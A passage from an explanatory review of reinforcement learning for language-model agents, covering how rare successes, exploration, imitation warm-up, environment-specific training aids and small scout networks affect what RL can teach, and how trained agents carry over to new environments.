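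When the right switch was common in the games, RL taught the model both to wait and to switch. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when it is too early to switch, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. But when the games showed the right switch in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. These models still earned plenty of rewards by using the key on ordinary chests, so training made the key more likely and reduced the hammer's already low probability by between a quarter and a half.

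Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 didn't learn to switch on any of the nine rules, and 53 learned to switch on all nine. The same starting model could learn with one group size and fail with another, apparently by chance.

### Counting successful groups

To predict which runs would learn, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted the groups in which at least one attempt switches tools at the right time and wins. Wins with the key don't count. They calculated the probability $q_i$ that the base model would win problem $i$ by switching, and from it the number of successful groups to expect over a whole run:

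$$D = \sum_i r\left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

where $r$ is how many times the run presents each problem. They fitted a curve to 400 runs, all with models of 10.7 million parameters:

$$P(\text{the run learns to switch}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47 \log_{10} D}\right)$$

This gives about one chance in ten with 10 expected successful groups, even odds with 35, and nine in ten with 80.

Counting attempts instead of groups gives worse predictions, because a second successful attempt adds little to a group that the first has already tilted towards the hammer. In groups of 256, the usual 102,400 attempts make only 400 groups. The lock has changed in about 20 of them, so a run can have at most about 20 successful groups, however often the agent finds the hammer. One in ten of these runs learned to switch, compared with nine in ten for groups of 4 or 16.

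With the number of groups held constant, showing each problem 32 times instead of once raised the number of runs that learned from six in ten to all ten, because the agent improved at a problem as it practised. Nine of ten uninterrupted runs learned to switch, but splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts produced a run that learned in only three of ten cases.

A larger budget also made learning possible at a rate of one switch in 232 decisions, where every run had previously failed. With four and eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly as the curve predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget, or some four million attempts, to have an even chance of learning.

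The threshold of 35 groups is specific to this toy world and changes with the training recipe. In a separate set of 910 runs, the researchers varied the learning rate, optimiser, GRPO variant and model size (from 1.3 to 85 million parameters). Halving or quartering the learning rate could double or triple the number of groups a run needed. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, increased that number by about half. Model size made no detectable difference. In every setting, the number of groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems.

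Nobody has yet measured this threshold for a real agent. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an existing open model, but they couldn't run RL on it. It won only 60% of normal games and failed the rest mostly because it replied with invalid actions. The table at the start of this section therefore illustrates how fast the resources required grow, and its numbers are not forecasts for a web or coding agent.

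### What happens when there are no rewards at all?

The agents in the chest experiment could always win some games with the key. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on a task it never solved. They gave the model a list of the links in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The model found no correct path, so an ordinary variant of GRPO had nothing to learn from.

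They also tried three methods that should make better use of failures:

- VinePPO makes extra attempts from intermediate points in the reasoning and rewards steps that raise the success rate of those attempts.
- Rewarding Progress does something similar, but a second model can make the extra attempts.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one answer right out of several, which encourages variety.

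None of the four methods received a reward for a correct path, although two of them ran for about five times as long as the others. VinePPO can distinguish good steps from bad ones only if some of the extra attempts succeed, and none did. For Rewarding Progress, Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models that could already solve about 65% or 85% of these graphs. This provided a signal for half or more of the steps, but the model in training still solved nothing and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the model in training to guide it. Best-of-N training became unstable because it penalises failures heavily when nearly every attempt fails.

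All four methods succeeded on a smaller graph, with three branches of three nodes, where the base model's success rate started near 20%. This is an important check on the implementations, because Prakash and Buvanesh had to write several of them themselves. The large graph was also learnable, since the plain GRPO variant solved it after they added easier graphs to the training data. But comparing starting rates of zero and 20% doesn't show where in between RL begins to work.

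Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested lower success rates by training models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single maths problem, with one attempt per round and no baseline. When the base model solved the problem at least 10% of the time, the trained model became perfect at it after about 200 rounds. When the starting rate was below 5%, this took about 400 rounds. At that starting rate, 400 rounds would produce fewer than 20 successes, so RL can evidently work with few successes if they all concern the same problem.

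However, learning the very hard problem usually made the model worse at other maths problems. Its accuracy on them rose at first, then fell below the base model's, often just as it mastered the training problem. GRPO's advantage formula prevented the drop in two of five runs with Llama and three of five with Qwen. Hu and colleagues also tried a reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so that the models learned only from failures. Neither model learned even the training problem. Making one wrong answer less likely gives little guidance when there are so many others.

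Prompt optimisation is less limited by rare success because it can learn from feedback on failed attempts, as GEPA did in Tiwari and colleagues' path-finding task.

### Do models try enough different actions?

An agent's success rate depends on what it tries as well as what it knows. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among buttons with different average payouts. Google's Gemma 2 models had 50 presses to find the best of ten buttons. The 2-billion-parameter model tried only four on average, and the 9- and 27-billion models tried between six and seven. The models did most of this exploring in their first ten presses. If the best button is equally likely to be any of the ten, an agent that tries four will miss it 60% of the time.

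The smallest model had a strong tendency to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this but stuck to the best button it had found so far. Its main problem was failing to act on what it knew. When the researchers asked it to use UCB, a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, it worked out the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the one the formula recommended 21% of the time.

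RL reduced this greediness. The share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it had risen by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe, RL raised the same model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

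The bandits gave a reward after every press, so these agents always had rewards to learn from. In a long task that gives a reward only at the end, an agent that settles early on a few actions may never reach its first success. Schmied and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models from 2024, so their figures may not apply to current frontier models.

### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

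Researchers disagree about what a model gains when RL works. Some think RL only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, while others think RL can teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The usual test is to compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training, because a base model that can solve a problem at all should do so with enough attempts.

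Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

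Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest grade-school questions that the models could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL-trained model for 23. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by guessing. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, so it could have written them. But all these tasks need only a single answer, and Yue and colleagues mention the lack of multi-turn interaction as one possible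 reason for their result.

One reply is that RL needs to run for longer, and ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to run it longer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its base model on graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours. The table shows pass@k in percent.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 16 attempts | ProRL, 1 attempt |
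|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| 15 points | 10.0 | 60.2 | 100.0 |
| 20 points | 0.0 | 4.4 | 88.1 |

On the first two puzzles, the base model also reached 100% with enough attempts (64 and 512), so RL added only reliability. The gain on the 20-point puzzle looks more like a new ability, but the base model's 4.4% with 16 attempts suggests that it already succeeded very roughly once in 350 attempts. The ProRL model may also have learned the skill on easier graphs and then applied it to this one. The same paper lists other tasks on which the ProRL model could solve fewer problems than its base model.

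Longer training doesn't always help. In *BroRL* (2025), continuing the ProRL approach barely changed the average maths score, which went from 61.69 to 62.02. Using 512 attempts per problem raised it to 62.85. The count of successful groups doesn't explain this improvement, since the count is higher with many small groups than with a few large ones, but the improvement is only about a point.

### The same test on agents and early checkpoints

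The results might differ for search agents, because what they find in one search can determine what they search for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 search questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question. The table shows how many of 100 questions each model solved at least once.

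| Questions | Base | After supervised training | After RL | Gained / lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do. On the dependent searches, its lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found the opposite. But the evidence is weak. If RL had no effect on which questions the agent could solve, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The agent also appeared to gain the ability to solve three maths problems without any maths training, probably by chance. Sixty-four attempts are too few to show that an agent can't solve a question, since an agent with a 1% success rate fails all 64 about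 half the time.

The contrast with supervised training is stronger. On dependent searches, the RL model solved nine questions that the supervised model missed, and the reverse happened only once. Zhai and colleagues used the same 200 questions for both models, so the difference probably comes from learning by trial and error instead of copying expert searches.

Supervised training may also explain some of the disagreement about RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to versions saved along the way. On the version saved after 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When they did supervised training first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the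 supervised model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined what it had learned.

This doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their maths experiments and found a decline. Their base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the point where the base models overtake them. RL also failed with some random seeds on versions pretrained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. In one failed run, pass@32 got worse.

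The same experiments suggest that relevant knowledge mattered more than size in making a base model ready for RL. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. On harder maths problems, RL alone did worse than supervised training followed by RL. Group sizes of 5 and 64 led to similar final accuracy, but the smaller groups needed less computing, especially on hard questions.

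The dispute continues in theoretical work. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. RLVR means RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k.

### Coverage and the cost of exploration

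Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express the dependence on the base model mathematically. They compare the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi^*$, the best policy that training could produce, and define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the probabilities they give to any response $y$ to any prompt $x$:

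$$C = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This ratio is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before getting a good one by chance. If the best policy gives a certain good answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000.

They prove that every algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of $C$ samples to get close to the best policy. The bound can be lower if training strongly penalises changes to the base model, because the best policy then stays close to that model. A better algorithm can still reduce the number of samples that need a reward, by generating many responses and scoring only the most informative. This helps when a person or a laboratory has to do the scoring, but saves less when a program can score each attempt with little compute.

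The theory also suggests a way to handle long tasks with less computation. If the base model has a 50% chance of taking the right step at each of ten points, it produces a fully correct sequence about once in 1,024 attempts. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that the computation needed by an algorithm that explores step by step depends on the base model's coverage of single steps instead of whole sequences. Their proofs apply to a simplified class of models, similar to a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

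### How much of the dispute does the count explain?

In the chest experiment, the same RL method strengthened old habits in some runs and taught a new behaviour in others, the two outcomes that researchers disagree about. The result depended largely on the expected number of successful groups. If a run is too short for the agent to learn a rare solution, rewards for common solutions can make the rare one even less likely. Pass@1 then rises while pass@k falls, as Yue and colleagues found. A longer run, or a base model that succeeds more often, can produce enough successful groups for the agent to learn the same solution. This may have happened with ProRL on the 20-point graphs.

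The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new ability. Zhai and colleagues define it as solving a problem that the base model would never solve, however many attempts it made. Hardly anything would meet that definition if taken literally, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The models that learned to pick up the hammer all had some chance of doing so before training. But a developer who can run only a few attempts per task would reasonably say an agent has gained a new ability when it goes from succeeding once in 1,000 attempts to succeeding almost every time.

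The base model doesn't need to succeed at every problem it will later solve. In one chest run, the agent never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, but its probability of switching tools under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Succeeding on the other rules had taught it the general habit of changing tools after repeated failures. If problems share a skill, counting only the ones a base model can solve may therefore underestimate what RL can teach it.

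The count can be used as a check before training. If an agent fails 300 attempts in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%, and a run of a few thousand attempts is likely to be too short. If the expected number of successful groups is near the threshold, identical runs can end differently, so a single failed run is weak evidence that RL can't work on the task. The count doesn't explain why supervised training beforehand should change the effect of RL on pass@32, or why learning one very hard problem can make a model worse at others.

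## What can be done when the base model is too weak?

When a base model almost never succeeds, RL has too few successes to learn from. Before starting RL, developers can have the model imitate a stronger one, teach it how the environment works, or let a cheaper agent do the early exploring.

Even a modest rise in the success rate helps a lot. GRPO learns from a group only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. For a group of $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance of this as

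$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

In groups of eight, raising $p$ from 1% to 20% raises the share of useful groups from 8% to 83%. An agent would then need about 42 groups instead of 453 to collect the 35 successful groups that gave Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues even odds in their toy world.

These remedies also give the model information it didn't get from its own attempts, so a high final score may come more from the teacher than from RL. Separating the two effects requires scores for the untrained model, RL alone, the remedy alone, and the remedy followed by RL.

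### Imitating a stronger model

The usual remedy is to fine-tune the base model on another model's successful trajectories, with supervised learning, before starting RL. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, part of OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training data for agents. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 trajectories in which GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, fixed bugs in code. Then they ran RL for 45 rounds, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per round, for a total of about 23,000 attempts. The table shows success rates in percent.

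| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Easier command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Warm-up only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| Warm-up, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

RL alone made the model worse at fixing bugs but better at the easier command-line tasks. After warm-up, RL raised the bug-fixing score by 12 points and doubled the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks.

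The untrained model did poorly partly because of the interface. In the harness that the table uses, it fixed only 5.3% of the bugs, but in the harness that suited it best, it fixed 13.2% of the full 500-issue benchmark. A model that can't issue commands will fail however much it knows about code, but examples can quickly teach it how.

The gain from RL also depended heavily on the practice tasks. Before RL, the warmed-up model averaged 15.1% over the three benchmarks. Raoof and colleagues tried eight sets of practice tasks, and six changed this average by about a point or less. The best set, used for the run in the table, raised it to 21.7%. Two near-repeats of that run reached 19.7% and 21.2%, so the gain was not a fluke. But a developer who picked a different set would probably have concluded that RL added little.

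The best set consisted of programming-contest problems rewritten as short Python functions. The agent earned an average reward of about 0.5 on them, close to the point where a group is most likely to contain both successes and failures. That can't fully explain why this set worked best, because the agent started at about 0.54 on another set and its benchmark average hardly changed.

RL also used a lot of compute. It took 24 A100 GPUs about 46 hours, or 1,100 GPU-hours, while training on 10,000 examples took 160 GPU-hours on newer chips, not counting the teacher's compute. Towards the end of the RL run, the agent's attempts grew longer until about 80% timed out, and the average reward fell to 0.13. Raoof and colleagues kept a version of the model from before this collapse.

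Training on more teacher examples worked almost as well on average as adding RL. A model trained on 100,000 examples without RL averaged 27.4% over seven benchmarks, against 27.9% for warm-up followed by RL. On the full SWE-bench Verified, the model without RL scored higher, at 38.9% against 31.9%. Here, RL mainly replaced tens of thousands of teacher examples, which matters most when good examples are hard to get.

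### When should imitation stop?

Raoof and colleagues conclude that a lightly trained model gains more from RL than a heavily trained one, but they didn't run RL on their heavily trained model, so their results don't test the claim. It is still plausible. A model that has seen some examples can use the tools and solves enough tasks to produce groups of attempts that RL can learn from. With many more examples, it settles into the teacher's way of working, so its attempts at a task are more alike and RL has fewer alternatives to compare.

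In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) tested how long a small model should imitate a larger one before RL begins. They trained a student, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate a teacher, Llama-3.3-70B. They saved copies of the student at regular intervals during imitation and started a separate RL run from each copy. The timing of the switch matters to a developer with a fixed computing budget, because the teacher's examples take much more computing to generate than the student's own attempts.

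The best time to switch from imitation to RL was early, but not immediately. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks that take two to five steps, pure imitation reached its peak after about 11 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Runs that switched to RL early matched this peak with about 6 exaFLOPs. Both figures include the computation used for the teacher's failed attempts, which Vattikonda and colleagues threw away.

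The best training settings depended on how much imitation training a model had received. Models with little or none benefited from error messages and from a curriculum that concentrated on partly mastered tasks, but a model with extensive imitation training did not. A strong discount on later rewards worked well for models with extensive imitation training but hurt the others. Using the same settings for every model can therefore accidentally favour one starting point. To guard against this, Vattikonda and colleagues sampled 1,370 combinations of settings.

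They also tested on WorkArena, which has 33 tasks in business software, such as ordering equipment or sorting a list. The next table adds a study of a much stronger base model. *NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to find the files that need to change to fix a reported bug, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the teacher. The *NINJA* scores are top-five accuracy and the others are success rates, all in percent.

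| Task | Untrained | RL only | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 5.3 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 35.7 | – |
| WorkArena | 8.3 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| MiniWoB++ | 29.5 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Finding files | 79.3 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 90.6 | 84.0 |

In the first two rows, where the base model solved less than a tenth of the tasks, RL achieved nothing on its own but added 12 and 7 points after imitation. On MiniWoB++, where the base model already solved almost a third, RL added 14 points without imitation and 12 with it. So imitation warm-up makes RL possible for a very weak model, but for a moderately capable one, the gains from imitation and RL mostly add up.

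Imitation accounts for 60% to 75% of the total improvement in the first three rows, but only about a quarter in the last, where the base model was already good at the task. Imitation alone didn't take the student past its teacher at finding files or on MiniWoB++, but RL did, though only slightly on MiniWoB++.

Even a capable base model can need imitation training before RL. Fang and colleagues also measured whether the agent found the right function inside the file. RL alone lowered this score from 71.1% to 69.5%, while imitation followed by RL raised it to 77.3%. They attributed the difference to malformed answers and failed tool calls, which imitation had largely eliminated before RL began.

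In WorkArena, 14 of the 33 tasks remained completely unsolved after imitation and RL. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limits and the lack of rewards. If the teacher never solves a task, it can't supply a successful example, so the student has to find one by chance.

### Choosing the teacher

The strongest available model isn't always the best one to imitate. Raoof and colleagues had five models generate examples for the same tasks and trained Qwen3-8B on each set. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks itself but produced the worst student, which averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. The students in this comparison were trained only by imitation, so it doesn't show how a poor choice of teacher affects later RL.

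Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Plan Before Search*. They wanted search agents to plan by breaking a question into an ordered list of smaller questions before the first search. They mainly rewarded the right answer, but gave partial credit for a valid plan if the answer was completely wrong.

RL without any warm-up failed in different ways on different models, as shown partly by their entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's entropy started at about 0.06 and stayed there. The model wrote plans in the right format but did not follow them in its later reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base trained normally for about 50 steps, then its entropy rose past 2.5, its output became malformed and the rewards disappeared.

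Only Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to plan through RL alone, and only if it first learned to summarise what each search had found. A plan is of little use to an agent that can't yet extract an answer from the documents. When Qian and colleagues put planning first, training became unstable and the rewards collapsed.

They then used this 3-billion-parameter model as a teacher to generate 4,500 good trajectories for other models to imitate before their own RL. For comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated another 4,500. The table shows the share of questions answered exactly right after RL, averaged over seven question sets.

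| Student | Examples from the 72B model | Examples from the trained 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8% | 45.3% |

The differences in accuracy are small, but training stability differed noticeably. After imitating the 72-billion-parameter model, the second and third students collapsed during RL in several runs, and the table gives their best scores before collapsing. Their training stayed stable after they imitated the smaller model.

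Qian and colleagues attribute this to how close the examples are to what the student could have written itself. A small model can copy the surface of a large model's reasoning but can't reliably reproduce it, so it starts RL from behaviour that it can't sustain. This may well be right, but the small teacher also had the advantage of two earlier rounds of RL on this procedure, which the large one lacked. Testing a 72-billion-parameter teacher with the same training would show which of these mattered.

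In this case, the examples came from RL on one small model, not from a stronger model. RL on the student then raised its score from 37.9% after imitation to 43.0%. Warm-up helped most where the base model was weakest. Llama-3.2-3B-Base followed instructions poorly, so it scored 23.4% with an earlier RL method that had no warm-up or planning. It scored 40.8% with the full procedure. The other eleven models that Qian and colleagues tried gained between 0.6 and 6.4 points.

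### Teaching the rules of the environment

A model may also fail because it can't make sense of its observations. In the text version of Sokoban, each observation is a grid of symbols such as `#` for a wall and `X` for a box. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of about 164 on these grids, compared with 6 on ALFWorld's plain English. A perplexity of 164 means that the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 164 equally likely options, even though the game has only seven symbols.

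They found that ordinary RL could reduce the variety of the agent's solutions in these unfamiliar environments. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B in Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

| Training | Sokoban, pass@1 / pass@8 | FrozenLake, pass@1 / pass@8 | Sudoku, pass@1 / pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
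| Ordinary RL | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL with clearer observations | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| Rules first, then RL with clearer observations | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

With ordinary RL, one model's pass@8 fell in Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, while its pass@1 rose a little in two of them. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose. Chen and colleagues tested four models in total. In FrozenLake, pass@8 fell in all four, but in Sokoban it fell clearly in only one and rose in two. In Sudoku, the other three models had solved nothing to begin with, so their pass@8 could not fall.

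The remedy, called SPA, has two parts. The first adds a sentence to each observation that states where things are, for example that the player is at (4,3), the box at (3,3) and the target at (1,4). The second is a supervised stage before RL. The model plays the game, describing the current state and predicting the next one at each turn. Chen and colleagues replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator, then train the model on the corrected record. This teaches the model what its moves do, even if it never wins a game.

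In Sokoban, the extra sentence alone accounts for 27 of the 34 points by which SPA beat ordinary RL. Changing the observation is a form of prompting, and it also raised a frozen model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 45.8% to 55.1% in Sokoban. In FrozenLake, the supervised stage accounted for most of the gain.

SPA doesn't need a stronger teacher, but it does need the simulator's true states. When Chen and colleagues left the model's own mistaken descriptions in the training record, the Sokoban score fell to 39.2%, worse than skipping the supervised stage and only adding the coordinates. Using data from random moves also lowered the score, to 20.2%. The length of the supervised stage mattered too, with a final score of 29.2% after one pass through the data and 59.8% after five.

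All these figures come from single runs, and a later test was less favourable. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, tried SPA on Qwen2.5-3B in a wider set of games. It did much better than ordinary RL in Sudoku (0.70 against 0.06) and better in one-box Sokoban (0.50 against 0.37). It did much worse in the slippery version of FrozenLake, where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction (0.41 against 0.74). Averaged over all the games, the two methods were level.

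### Letting small networks explore

SCOUT, a method from Wang and colleagues, explores with small neural networks called "scouts" instead of a language model. Each scout has about 10,000 parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as a small language model. It receives only the symbols on the board and picks from a short list of moves, so it can play an enormous number of games on an ordinary processor. It starts with random weights and learns by conventional RL.

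Once a scout plays well, a program converts its games into text, leaving the space for reasoning blank. The language model is trained to imitate these games, then trained further with RL, during which it has to fill in the reasoning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on a scale from 0 to 1. The scouts in the table use DQN, a standard RL method and the better on average of the two that Wang and colleagues tried. The cube is a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube scrambled with three turns.

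| | Cube | Sokoban, two boxes | Sudoku | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| RL only | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Scout | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After imitating scouts | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| After imitation and RL | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, frozen | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Nearly four-fifths of the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.86 to 0.60) comes from the Rubik's cube, which makes up three of the ten settings. The two models scored about the same in FrozenLake, Sokoban and Sudoku.

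On the cube, almost all of the improvement came from imitating the scouts, since the language model scored 0.89 after imitation and RL added only a point. In Sudoku, most of the improvement came from RL, which raised the score from 0.29 after imitation to 0.97, above the scout's own 0.80. RL still needed the imitation stage, because it reached only 0.06 when it started from the untrained model. Across all ten settings, imitation added 0.55 to the score and RL added 0.13.

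Wang and colleagues also tried scouts that had completed only a tenth of their training. These solved 34% of the cubes and 55% of the Sudokus. The language model that imitated them solved 27% and 42% before RL, and 60% and 98% after it. RL therefore supplied more than half of the improvement on both puzzles when the scouts were weak. It fully compensated for the weak scouts in Sudoku but not on the cube, where a fully trained scout led to 90%.

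The method also used less compute. On the cube, 200 steps of RL on the untrained language model took 24 GPU-hours. SCOUT took 9.6 GPU-hours for imitation and the same number of RL steps, plus about ten minutes on a CPU for the scout. Most of the reduction came from shorter attempts during RL. The model wrote less because the examples it had learned from contained no written reasoning.

In one sense, RL is responsible for the whole improvement, because the scouts also learned by RL. They could make a huge number of attempts, which was impractical for the language model. A developer who only wanted these puzzles solved could use the scouts, which averaged 0.83, but the language model can combine skills. A single model that imitated scouts from five games and then practised each game in turn averaged 0.91, compared with 0.37 for one that practised the same games without the scouts' examples.

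Scouts need a compact description of the situation and a short list of possible moves. Wang and colleagues extended the method to pictures of Sokoban and FrozenLake, but an agent has to write search queries in WebShop and code in SWE-bench. A network with 10,000 parameters can't do either, so the examples for tasks like these still have to come from another language model or from people.

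## How far does an agent trained in one environment carry over to others?

Most of the studies so far tested agents in the environment where they had trained. In real use, an agent may face harder tasks than it trained on or a website it has never seen, and its developers may later train it on something else. RL helps a great deal with harder tasks in a familiar environment, but much less in new environments, where it sometimes makes performance worse. Agents trained in one environment after another usually keep most of what they learned earlier.

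The main evidence is a March 2026 study by Xi and colleagues, who used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft, ALFWorld and BabyAI, with eight attempts per task. In the tests, every agent also made eight attempts per task, with up to 20 turns per attempt. The scores for SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld are success rates in percent. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

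### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. They then trained agents on only one kind. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
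| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points, which is 94% of the gain from training on the hard tasks themselves. The share was about the same in ALFWorld and BabyAI but lower in TextCraft (76%) and SearchQA (64%). A hard WebShop request uses the same search box and buttons as an easy one, so an agent that has learned to operate the shop has probably learned most of what it needs.

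The agents also took fewer turns. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 4.2 turns per attempt instead of 10.8 and wrote about a quarter as much text.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones usually helped slightly. Across two model sizes and five environments, this order beat the reverse order in nine of ten cases, by about two points on average. It beat training on a mixture of all tasks in seven of ten cases, by an average of 0.6 points. That 0.6-point difference means little, partly because three of the 7-billion-parameter model's overall scores for mixed training are inconsistent with the separate scores for easy and hard tasks in the same table.

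### New environments

Training in ALFWorld raised the success rate there by 79 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 65 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. Across five experiments, each using a different environment for training, scores in the other four environments rose by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. The next table gives the larger model's results, with the training environment in bold.

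| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
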